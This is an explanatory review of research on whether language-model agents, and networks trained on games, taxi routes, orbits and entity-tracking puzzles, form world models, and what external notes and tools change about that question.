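# When Memory and Tools Change What a Language-Model Agent Knows About Its Environment

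## World models, rules of thumb and memory outside the model

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. A program gives the model a description of its surroundings, the model writes an action, and the program carries out the action and reports the result. Developers often also let the agent keep notes between attempts, look things up in a collection of documents, or write and run small programs. Agents frequently do better with these aids, but it is less clear why. The aids may give the agent a world model, meaning a representation of an environment's states and rules that the agent uses to answer many different questions about it. They may instead only prompt better actions.

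Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, tested several models on NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game with many interacting rules. The models played ten games, used them to revise a stock of notes and small Python programs, and then played ten new games, repeating this cycle forty times. The models themselves never changed. Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from about 2,000 in the first few rounds to about 6,000 in the last few. In an early game, Opus 5.5 tried to pray by sending raw keystrokes, and its character died while praying. It then wrote itself a rule to pray only through a control program it had written, and in a later game a prayer sent that way healed the character.

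The score would go up on either of two readings. On one, Claude Opus 5.5 and its notes now have a model of how prayer works in NetHack. Prayer can rescue a character close to death, but a character who prays again too soon angers the god. An agent with a model of prayer could predict the result of praying twice in a row, or notice that a changed version of the game no longer followed the old rule. On the other reading, the note is a reminder that gives the model a better command at the right moment, and the agent can't answer any other question about prayer better than before.

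Keeping a notebook does not always raise an agent's score. Under the same procedure, Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at roughly 700 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from about 570 to 420. Singh and colleagues also caution that their design does not separate the benefit of playing the games from the benefit of spending extra computation on notes. Mitra and Saluja (2026) made a comparison of that kind in *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, using generated customer-service decisions. A larger model wrote notes for a small one, with or without seeing the small model's mistakes. Seeing the mistakes raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points, but about 60% of the total improvement came from simply trying out notes and keeping the ones that scored better. In both conditions the note-writer had the target rules in advance, so the notes could be useful without recording anything the agent had found out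 for itself.

### What can change while the model stays the same

Training sets a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns text into more text. A model is "frozen" when its weights no longer change, as in both experiments above. The model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, each layer of the network computes a vector called a hidden state. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to identify some property of the world from these hidden states, such as where a piece stands on a board.

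The context is the text the model can read at a given moment, including its instructions, the history of the task so far and any notes that have been added. A frozen model's hidden states depend only on its weights and the context. A note can therefore change those states only by entering the context, and a file that the agent never opens has no effect on them.

A scratchpad is intermediate text that the model writes into its context and reads back while it works. This text is lost with the context unless it is saved to an outside store, which can hold notes, records, files or programs. Retrieval selects items from the store and places them in the context. A tool call has an outside program do something, such as run a calculation, and returns the result to the context as text. The harness is the software that controls what goes into the context, what is saved and which tools the model has.

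| Part of the agent | Can it change while the weights are frozen? | Does it last into a fresh context? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Yes |
| Hidden states | Yes, with every token | No |
| Context, including any scratchpad | Yes, at every step | Only what the agent or harness saves |
| Outside store | Yes, whenever the agent or harness writes to it | Yes |
| Harness | Yes, if a developer or another model revises it | Yes |

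In their review *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) borrow the psychologist Donald Norman's observation that an external aid often changes the task without changing the user's ability. A shopping list lets people recognise what to buy, which is easier than recalling it, but does not improve their memory. Much of a notebook's benefit to an agent may be of this kind, and such a gain does not require the agent to form a new model of anything.

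### A definition, and what it rules out

People use "world model" loosely enough that two researchers can argue about one without meaning the same thing. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that experimenters can test. Their illustration is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The world *W* is a living room. A camera, which they write as a function *α*, turns the room into input for the network. The early layers *f*₁ convert that input into an internal state, and the later layers *f*₂ convert the internal state into commands for the motors. Now let *M* be a simplified description of the room, say the robot's position on a floor plan, and let *φ*₁ be the function that gives the correct description for any actual state of the room. The internal state contains the world model *M* if some simple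 function *g* can read the description off it correctly:

*φ*₁ = *g* ∘ *f*₁ ∘ *α*

Filming the room, running the early layers on the footage and reading off the position with *g* must give the same answer as describing the room directly. *g* must be simple (linear, for instance), because a sufficiently complex *g* could work out the position by itself, and we would wrongly attribute that work to the network.

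Some trivial cases still qualify, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them. They call a model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the position straight from the camera image, because otherwise the network has contributed nothing. The model is not "emergent" if the position can be read just as simply from the motor commands, because then the task forced the network to compute it. A model is "causal" only if some aspect of the output depends on it, since a network might contain an accurate floor plan that its later layers don't use. Their example of a causal model comes from a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers held that neuron at one value, the network wrote favourable text, and at another value it wrote unfavourable text.

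The definition does not mention good performance. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. Some agent memories come close to being such a table. *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had agents replay the same text adventure from the same starting point. After each attempt, the system stored entries pairing an exact game state with an action and the points it had earned. When that state came up again, the harness could add a hint that the action had worked before. In the game *Detective*, the full system collected 94% of the points available over a session, against 21% for an agent that did not learn. It still collected 82% without the stored entries, but only 52% without the rewriting of its instructions between attempts. The revised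 instructions therefore contributed more to the gain than the table did. They might have described how the game works or just given a route through it, and we cannot tell which from the scores.

The definition covers the representation of a state but deliberately leaves out the effects of actions. An agent that plans needs both, because it has to work out where a move would lead before making it.

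### Othello, chess and the pull of rules of thumb

The usual alternative to a world model is a collection of heuristics, rules of thumb that give good answers in familiar cases without representing why the answers are right. Researchers have used a network trained on the board game Othello to argue for both. In work first released in 2022, Kenneth Li and other researchers trained it only on lists of legal moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They could still use probes to read the contents of each square from its hidden states. When they altered those hidden states to flip a disc on the internal board, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, which is evidence of a causal model in the sense above.

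Later researchers looked more closely at how the network makes its predictions and found a variety of brittle heuristics. Li and colleagues accept this in their paper on definitions, and their acceptance carries some weight because the paper's lead author also led the original experiment. They think a network can contain a world model that explains only part of its behaviour. That seems right, so whether a network has a world model or heuristics is often a bad question. One can instead ask how much of the behaviour depends on the world model, and what happens in the cases where it does not.

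The results for chess are less encouraging. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models on chess moves and built opponents to induce illegal moves. They call a model sound if it continues every legal, unfinished game with a legal move. None of the 24 was sound. One model, trained to predict the next token in ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when White played the moves that the model itself rated likeliest, and in 97% when White chose moves to make an illegal reply as probable as possible. Familiar play therefore made the models look far more competent than they were. In most of the models, the board that a probe could extract also had no causal role in the next prediction.

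Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. They treat the input and the hidden variables behind it as strings of bits, and measure the complexity of a function by its degree, which is roughly the largest number of bits it has to combine at once. Suppose training favours solutions with the lowest total degree. For any single task, a direct route from input to answer then never costs more than a route that recovers the hidden variables first and computes the answer from them. With many tasks the balance can tip, because one recovery step serves them all. If *d* is the number of hidden variables, the shared representation *Φ* wins when

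Σ deg(*h*ᵢ | *Φ*) > *d*²

where deg(*h*ᵢ | *Φ*) is the saving in degree on task *i* from starting with the representation. The theorem concerns how training shapes weights, and it does not carry over to a frozen model with a notebook. But it fits the intuition that a system with only one thing to do has little reason to model the world, and it is a reason to distrust any test that looks at a single score.

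### Represented, used, revised

Discussions of what agents know tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

Information is *represented* if it can be found somewhere in the system, and *used* if behaviour depends on it. A successful probe is evidence that hidden states represent the information. The way to show that the information is used is to change the hidden state, or the stored note, and see whether the behaviour changes to match. In the chess experiments, and in later ones on maps inferred from text, probes could read some information that the model did not use for the task.

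Information is *revised* if the agent changes it when good evidence calls for a change and otherwise leaves it alone. Li and colleagues' definition doesn't require this. Revision is different from keeping track of a state. The Othello network updates its internal board after each move, but the rules never vary, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the rules of Othello changed halfway through. A NetHack agent would face that problem if its saved rule about prayer stopped working.

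When an agent keeps notes in an outside store, it is easy to show what information they represent, since anyone can open the file and read it, but harder to show that the agent uses them. In one of the chess runs by Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.5 repeatedly left itself an instruction to load its saved move-picking program at once, but in game after game it spent its first steps listing and reading files instead.

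### Who or what has learned

When an agent with frozen weights improves by using a notebook, the improvement may belong to the model together with its current context, and last only while the relevant text stays in that context. Or the learner may be the whole system of model, store and harness, which keeps what it has gained after the context is gone.

Some results suggest that the knowledge is in the external memory. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a frozen agent with an external memory had 2.6 times the single-attempt success rate of a version that only retrieved from a fixed collection. The accumulated memories remained useful when the researchers gave them to a different model, so the knowledge in them can hardly be in the weights. But how much a memory helps depends on the model using it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that files kept between sessions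 of the card game *Slay the Spire* improved the model's play three times as much as they improved Claude Opus 4.8's. The files help only if the model can write good ones and act on them, so in this case the whole system is a better candidate for where the knowledge is.

The model that writes the stored text can be different from the model that reads it. In *Meta-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash played text adventures while GPT-5 studied the transcripts and rewrote the player's instructions between attempts. In the game *Balances*, the player averaged 7.33 points with fixed instructions and 13.67 with the rewritten ones. GPT-5 worked out whatever was learned about the game, and Gemini 3 Flash received it as text, so describing this as "the agent learning its environment" obscures which model did the learning.

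### Otto's notebook

Philosophers had this argument about people before anyone had it about software. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Inga, who hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs in a notebook that he always carries. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

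1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind. The belief was sitting in her memory, available when needed.
2. What makes the stored information a belief is the part it plays in guiding what she does, together with her desires and other beliefs.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the same part for him.
4. Whether information lies inside or outside the skin makes no difference by itself.
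5. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and his notebook is part of what makes this true.

They support the third premise with a variant of the case. If Otto's twin had mistakenly written "51st Street", he would have walked there, just as Inga would have if she had misremembered the address. This is a causal intervention on a stored note, and the same test works on an agent.

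Clark and Chalmers count a notebook as part of its owner's mind only if the owner relies on it as Otto does. He consults his constantly, can get at it easily, and trusts what he finds there without checking. They also consider requiring that he endorsed each entry at some earlier time. Current agents meet these criteria unevenly. In the hard chess condition that Singh and colleagues ran, GPT-5.5 used its saved material at nearly every relevant decision in rounds two to eight, but at only 32–50% of them from round nine on, although the material had not changed. This drop makes it harder to count the material as part of the agent's mind in the later rounds.

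Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject the argument because an object can be coupled to a thinking system without being part of the thinking. The metal strip in a thermostat bends in response to the room's temperature, but the bending happens only in the strip. They add that real cognition involves states with meaning of their own, while ink on paper means something only because readers have agreed that it does. Clark answers that he never argued from coupling alone. He counts the notebook as part of the thinking because of the role it plays, which the close coupling makes possible. Adams and Aizawa deny that a notebook plays the same role as human memory, which has quirks no notebook shares, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list.

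Whether the notebook and the memory play the same role depends on how finely the role is described. Both can guide a person to the museum, but they differ in the details that experimental psychology studies. The appeal to a state's own meaning separates a language model from its files less clearly than it separates Otto's brain from his notebook, because it is disputed whether a model's hidden states have meaning of their own. Zhou and colleagues use Clark and Chalmers only to make the practical point that where the agent ends and its environment begins is a design choice that affects performance.

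Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, turn that point into mathematics. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some different observation came earlier. A reader who marks her place by folding the corner of a page, and later finds a folded page, can be certain that she once saw that page unfolded. They prove that a history *H* containing an artifact can always lose at least one observation without any loss for predicting the next one. For the shortened history *H*′,

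*I*(*O*ₜ₊₁; *H*) = *I*(*O*ₜ₊₁; *H*′)

where *I* measures how much the history tells about the coming observation *O*ₜ₊₁. They then define external memory by a trade-off. An agent externalises memory if, once the artifacts are gone, an agent of the same design needs more internal capacity to perform as well.

Their experiments use simple learners that look for a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. A learner with 16 adjustable weights per action and the shortest path visible on the floor earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. The path therefore replaced up to 48 weights per action. The effect also appeared, less consistently, with random paths and landmarks, and at one learner size with the learner's own fading trail. The learners received no reward specifically for using the paths, landmarks or trail.

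The theorem requires certainty about the past, which few real notes provide, and the learners adjust their weights as they go, unlike a frozen language model. The results are still good evidence that an environment can function as memory in Clark and Chalmers's sense, but not that the agent understands its environment better. Martin and colleagues observe that when there is a path on the floor, a few pixels are enough to pick a rewarding move. The learner with the trail can therefore use a simpler rule and has less need of a map than the learner without it.

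## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: accurate predictions without a coherent model

When an agent keeps a notebook, a good score may reflect knowledge in its weights, its context or its files. In a simpler case, researchers have trained a small network from scratch on one kind of sequence, with no notes and nothing to look up, so anything it has learned about the rules of its world must be in its weights. Even then, near-perfect performance has turned out to be weak evidence that the network has a world model.

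In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each network receives a starting intersection, a destination and the turns so far, each in one of eight compass directions, and predicts the next turn. It is never given the map, which has 4,580 intersections. One network was trained on shortest routes and another on random walks. The first network found the true shortest route 97% of the time between pairs of intersections that were not in its training data. Nearly every turn that either network predicted was legal, and a probe could recover the taxi's current intersection from the hidden states more than 90% of the time.

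A high rate of legal moves can be very weak evidence that a program tracks the state of a game. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four on a grid seven columns wide and 1,000 rows high, where the players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

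### Same state, same continuations

Their own tests are stricter and apply to any world that forms a finite automaton, which has a limited number of states and a fixed rule that gives the next state for each legal move. Manhattan qualifies if a state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s that two histories lead to the same state of the smallest such automaton exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. So if two histories lead to different states, some continuation is legal after only one of them, although the difference may take many moves to appear.

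A corridor of three rooms, A, B and C, can show how the tests work. A walker starts in A and steps left (L) or right (R), but cannot go left from A or right from C. No legal walk contains three consecutive steps in the same direction. Suppose a network has learned only this rule, and accepts any step that does not make three in a row. The walker is in B after every odd-numbered step, and both directions are legal from B, so any step the network accepts there is legal.

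*Compression* measures whether a network treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. The walks RLRR and RRLR both end in C, but our network accepts another R after RRLR and rejects it after RLRR, so it scores 0 on this pair. For the taxi networks, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after one history and checked whether the network also gave every step a probability above 1% after the other history. If any step failed, the pair scored 0. The compression score is the average over many pairs.

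*Distinction* measures whether a network separates histories that lead to different states. Let *A* be the set of continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second, and let *B* contain the shortest of these, meaning those that are legal from both states until their last step. *A*ₘ and *B*ₘ are the corresponding sets according to the network. Then

recall = |*B* ∩ *A*ₘ| / |*B*|  and  precision = |*B*ₘ ∩ *A*| / |*B*ₘ|

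The walk R ends in room B and the walk RR ends in room C. With continuations of up to three steps, *B* contains R and LRR. The network correctly accepts R only after the first walk, but it wrongly accepts LRR after both, so its recall is 1/2. Its precision is 1 because the one difference it identifies is real.

The taxi networks had the following scores, where 1 is perfect. For the last three rows, the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones, and the network had to continue the route from there.

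| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next turn | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced | 0.00 | 0.74 |

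The network that excelled at finding shortest routes usually failed to recognise when two histories had brought the taxi to the same place. Forcing one turn in a hundred spoiled almost a third of its routes. The random-walk network coped much better with forced turns, but it too failed on half of the compression pairs. It would have passed on every pair if the test had looked only one turn ahead.

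Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes. They added a nonexistent street only when a route made no sense without it. This map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network had not simply learned the right map and made occasional mistakes in following it.

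The same tests gave very different results for two Othello networks that had scored about equally on the older tests. The network trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 for compression, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When a tenth of the championship network's moves were replaced, only 5% of its games stayed legal. Strong players ignore most of the moves open to them, so their games contain little evidence about which bad moves are legal. Shortest routes likewise contain little evidence about the streets they leave out.

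### A map inside one of the networks

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026) examined the hidden states of the random-walk network and found an accurate map. From these states, they could correctly identify 99.6% of the intersections at least 90% of the time. For intersections held out of its training, their probe correctly predicted where a legal turn would lead in 89% of cases.

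They also showed that the network uses the map. They edited the hidden state to encode a different intersection, one turn away from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then predicted the correct turn from the new position. When they edited in a random intersection instead, it predicted that turn in only 8%. The network also has a representation of the destination's direction, which they call a goal compass. Without it, the taxi still made legal turns but reached distant destinations 23% of the time, down from 94%.

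Beckmann and colleagues found that this network did badly on compression because it loses track of the taxi's position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions, so when the signal for the correct intersection is weak, a wrong one can override it. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and still has at least 20 to go. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data, but 57% of the routes that left the map in the new tests went wrong in them. In each of 146 pairs from the compression test, the hidden states encoded the correct shared intersection after both histories. The 94 of these pairs that failed did so later, during the continuation. A network can therefore fail the compression test even if it encoded the correct state at first.

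Strengthening the correct position signal after each turn raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. This increase supports the explanation, but it closes only about a third of the gap to a perfect score.

The more favorable finding does not extend to the network trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of its intersections at least 90% of the time, though this is a stricter measure than the average accuracy used in the original study. The network did have a working sense of the direction to its destination, which, together with a great many familiar routes, was apparently enough to find the shortest path almost every time.

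The training objective matters as well as the routes. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a network on Manhattan taxi rides to predict its own next hidden state along with the next turn, and the map they reconstructed from its routes looked more like Manhattan. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small networks of equal size. A probe correctly predicted where a turn would lead 95% of the time for the network trained with the added objective and 82% for the one trained without it.

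### Extrapolating from a few examples

These networks had been trained on route-finding. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examined how a trained network handles a new task with very little data. A few examples don't determine the answer for every other case, so the network has to extrapolate, and its tendency to extrapolate in one way rather than another is its *inductive bias*. A network with a world model should extrapolate according to the states of that world.

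In the corridor, the test would go like this. Give each room a random label, say 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. Fine-tune the network, which means continuing its training briefly, on a few walks with the label of the room where each walk ends. Then have it predict labels for new walks. Repeat this with many random labellings, each time starting from a fresh copy of the original network, and compute

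*R* = P(same prediction | same state)

*D* = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary because a network that always predicts the same label gets a perfect *R* without learning anything about the rooms.

In a corridor with five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 for *R* and 0.68 for *D*. An LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the transformer's top predicted move was legal more than 99% of the time, but the model scored only 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning. By this measure, learning to play Othello had not made the network more likely to extrapolate based on the state of the board.

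It had still learned something about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained both networks to tell which colour had more discs, the one that had learned Othello reached 96% accuracy and the other 75%. The first network's predictions for two different boards were also more alike when both boards allowed the same next moves, which suggests it had partly grouped boards by what a player could do next. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi network, alongside an accurate map. The grouping was useful there because the network's next turn is still legal if it confuses two intersections with the same exits.

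### Orbits without gravity

In the best-known experiment of their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict planetary orbits would also learn the force that explains them. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also explained much besides orbits.

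They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of planets' positions were almost exact (*R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. For our own solar system they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. Newton's law is

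*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁))

which leaves out distance altogether. These formulas describe the predictions, and nobody need suppose that the network computes the cosine of a cosine. But the data were good enough to find the right law: a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities led the same search to Newton's formula all five times.

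Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins are no more closely related than those for distant bins, so the network has to learn which bins are close together. The published network had learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly apply an inverse-square law. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as plain numbers. Small errors then built up from step to step, and they fixed this by adding noise to the past positions during training.

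This still did not produce Newton's law. The result depended on how many past positions the network had in its context. With 100, a probe could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less well. With only two, it could recover the force almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough for Newton's equations because they give the planet's location and approximate velocity, and the equations need nothing else from the past. The network with the longer context also made more accurate predictions.

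So the best predictor was the one that, like Kepler, described orbits as ellipses. That description is correct, so it would be odd to say the predictor had no model of an orbit. Its model was different from the one the force test checks for, and a verdict of "no world model" depends on which questions the model is supposed to answer. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force-based version would carry over to situations unlike those in training. Their setting was also easier, because the sun always had the same mass and the force depended on position alone. Their probes show that the force was represented, but not that it was used.

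Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the fine-tuning itself. They repeated the orbit experiment with the network's weights frozen, and trained only a linear probe to predict the force from its hidden states. On orbits outside the training range, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw coordinates, so much of the accuracy came from the network's processing. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuning data contained suns of only one mass, and training on this data had weakened the network's representation of speed and distance.

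Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction, by making a network appear to have already learned something it hadn't. One of their networks had failed to learn a simulation of exploding stars, and a linear probe on it was off by 140% on average. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%.

This is a strong objection to using fine-tuning to find out what a network's weights contain. It is a weaker objection to using fine-tuning to study how the network extrapolates when it learns something new, which was Vafa and colleagues' aim. If a little training on forces destroys the information about distance, then the network had that information but was not disposed to build on it.

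### Chess from unfamiliar positions

Detours take a network away from familiar sequences, but they are mostly not chosen to cause errors. Balogh and Jelasity, whose opponents induced illegal moves from all 24 of their chess networks, compared several ways of choosing detours. One came from a hard version of Vafa and colleagues' taxi test, in which each detour is the legal turn that the network rates least likely. Against a chess network trained on ten million random games, an opponent that chose its moves this way induced an illegal move in 52% of games. Random moves did so in 67%, and the strongest opponent, which aimed directly for an illegal reply, succeeded far more often. A network that survives the detours may therefore still fail against a stronger opponent.

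Networks trained on human games looked the safest when games began with ten moves from the training data. The strongest opponent then induced an illegal move from the network trained on 16 million human games less than 40% of the time. That rose to 86% when games began with 60 random legal moves. The rules of chess are the same in both cases, so the network's apparent grasp of them depended on staying close to positions that people reach. Many of the networks also became suddenly unreliable once a game went past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data.

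The chess networks seem to fail differently from the taxi network. Balogh and Jelasity had one opponent choose moves that would make a probe misread the board. When the network trained on ten million random games then made illegal moves, 86% of them were also illegal on the board that the probe read. Errors in that board therefore cannot explain most of the failures, whereas the taxi network failed because it mistracked its position on a map that it did use.

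### From trained weights to agents with notes

These experiments show that a network can predict very accurately even if its weights don't hold the states and rules of its world in a form that is useful for other tasks. Behaviour alone is also a poor guide to what the weights hold. The compression scores suggested that the random-walk network had no coherent map, but probing and editing its hidden states revealed one.

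Test results are even harder to interpret when an agent can write notes and look things up. Suppose a taxi agent writes down its current intersection and destination after every turn, and continues from that note alone. Two histories that lead to the same state leave the same note, so the agent passes the compression test whatever its weights contain. If it can also look up the streets at each intersection, it can handle detours as well. The whole system then has a map, but we can't tell from the test whether the model has acquired one.

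The compression measure can also penalise an agent for learning. Manhattan's streets were the same on every ride, and the taxi networks had learned them during training. An agent in an unfamiliar city has to learn the streets as it drives. If it reaches the same corner by two different routes, it will have seen different parts of the city on each, so its predictions about what lies ahead should differ. The measure would count that difference as a mistake. A test for agents has to distinguish the state of the environment from what the agent has had a chance to learn about it.

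A more basic problem is that the inductive bias probe works by changing the weights, and a frozen agent's weights are fixed. Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version that put the examples in the context instead. They tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models in 2025. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, but did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other positions were poor, although the models' training data must have included plenty of text about Newton's law. The trial covered only five solar systems, but it suggests that a model can have a law in its weights and still not use it when the context calls for it.

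In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also tested language models that could use a scratchpad. They gave the models puzzles about seating three people in three seats, where a state is the set of seatings still possible given the clues so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the full seating, but scored 0.21 for compression because it often judged a further clue possible after one set of clues and impossible after another set that left the same seatings open. The models reasoned in writing before every answer, so we can't tell from the scores whether the writing helped them keep track of the state.

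## Objects moved between boxes: what writing down each step changes

The seating puzzles left open whether writing helps a model keep track of a changing state. Puzzles about objects in boxes suit that question better, because a simple program can compute the correct state after every sentence, and a model can attempt the same puzzle with or without a scratchpad. Here is a short one:

*The key is in Box 0, the lamp is in Box 1, the coin is in Box 2. Put the ring into Box 1. Remove the coin from Box 2. Move the key in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the …*

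The right answer is the lamp, the ring and the key. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined how models solve such puzzles when they have to answer immediately. Each puzzle had seven boxes and up to twelve changes, with objects drawn from a set of 100. The models were Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, which date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than current frontier systems.

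### Gathering the answer at the end

A model could keep an inventory of every box and update it as it reads, or it could wait for the question and then collect only what it needs. Tang and colleagues tested for both strategies with probes on the hidden state of the last word before the answer. Their *global* probes, one for each object, predicted which box the object was in, if any. Their *local* probes predicted only whether the object was in the box being asked about.

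In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes' accuracy on objects mentioned in the puzzle stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes' accuracy came close to 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). A third set of probes identified which objects the text had mentioned, so the hidden state contained the objects but did not group them by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. The models therefore seem to gather the relevant information only once they reach the question.

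The accuracy of 0.9 overstates how well the local probes work, because most of the mentioned objects are in some other box and a probe can score well by usually answering "no". The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there belonged there. Probes on the box numbers in earlier sentences had nearly the same accuracy, 0.88, but they found only 29% of the objects and were right about only 13% of those they placed. The contents of a box become much easier to read after the question, but the probes still make many errors.

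Once the question arrives, the model seems to handle all the relevant sentences in parallel. If it worked through the changes one at a time, layer by layer, probes for the box's earlier contents should do best in earlier layers, and they did not. Tang and colleagues traced part of this process. Attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, match the box number in the question to the same number earlier in the text. They pass on the position of the object mentioned there, and later heads copy that object into the answer. This is closer to looking up the object in the text than to reading from a stored list of what each box contains.

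However, CodeLlama-13B is not very good at these puzzles: excluding empty boxes, it named the exact contents less than 30% of the time. The missing inventory may partly explain why it fails, rather than how a more capable model succeeds. Llama-3.1-70B got between 26% and 56% right under the same conditions, depending on how many changes affected the box, so its matching probe results are stronger evidence.

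Models do much better on ordinary stories. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short narratives in which people carry objects from place to place, and tested language models and 48 human readers on them. A model with 410 million parameters matched the humans. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost perfect at every level of complexity, while the humans' accuracy on open questions fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on the hardest ones they read. But the questions asked where an object ended up, and a model may be able to answer that by finding the last sentence in which someone moved it. High scores are therefore compatible with the lookup that Tang and colleagues describe.

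### Reading a whole world from hidden states

*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, November 2026) reports a result that seems at first to contradict Tang and colleagues. Liu used stories in which four people walk between six rooms, picking up and putting down three objects. A story might say that Mary picks up the milk, and then that she walks to the garden. The milk is now in the garden, although the second sentence does not mention it. Liu used the hidden states of a frozen Qwen2.5-7B to recover the location of every object after every sentence, with 98.1% accuracy.

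A simple linear probe reached only 42.0%. The successful decoder predicted where each person was and who held each object, and it had learned when such facts tend to change and when they stay the same. A fixed rule then gave the object's location:

- If somebody holds the object, it is where that person is.
- If nobody holds it, it is where it was after the previous sentence.

When Liu kept this rule but had the decoder judge people and holders separately for each sentence, accuracy dropped to 46.2%. The hidden states evidently contained good information about what each sentence changed, but carrying unchanged facts forward depended heavily on the decoder.

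So the two studies don't clearly conflict. They used different models and read different tokens, but neither found a complete inventory that a simple probe could extract from a single hidden state. The 98.1% result comes from Qwen2.5-7B and the decoder together, and it doesn't show that Qwen2.5-7B uses such an inventory itself. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model requires a simple readout for this reason.

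### A removal that applies to every box

Removal is harder for a model that answers by lookup, because the sentence that removes the coin also mentions it. Tang and colleagues found that the models mark the removed object with a *remove tag*. The tag lowers that object's rank among the possible answers whichever box the question is about, so removing the coin from Box 2 also makes it a less likely answer for Box 1.

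Probes could read the tag from the hidden states of two words in the removal sentence, the object's name and the box number, and were more accurate at the box number. When Tang and colleagues erased the tag at the object's name in the early layers, the model listed the removed object again. Erasing it at the box number did not have this effect, so the model had represented which box the object came from there but did not use that information when listing objects.

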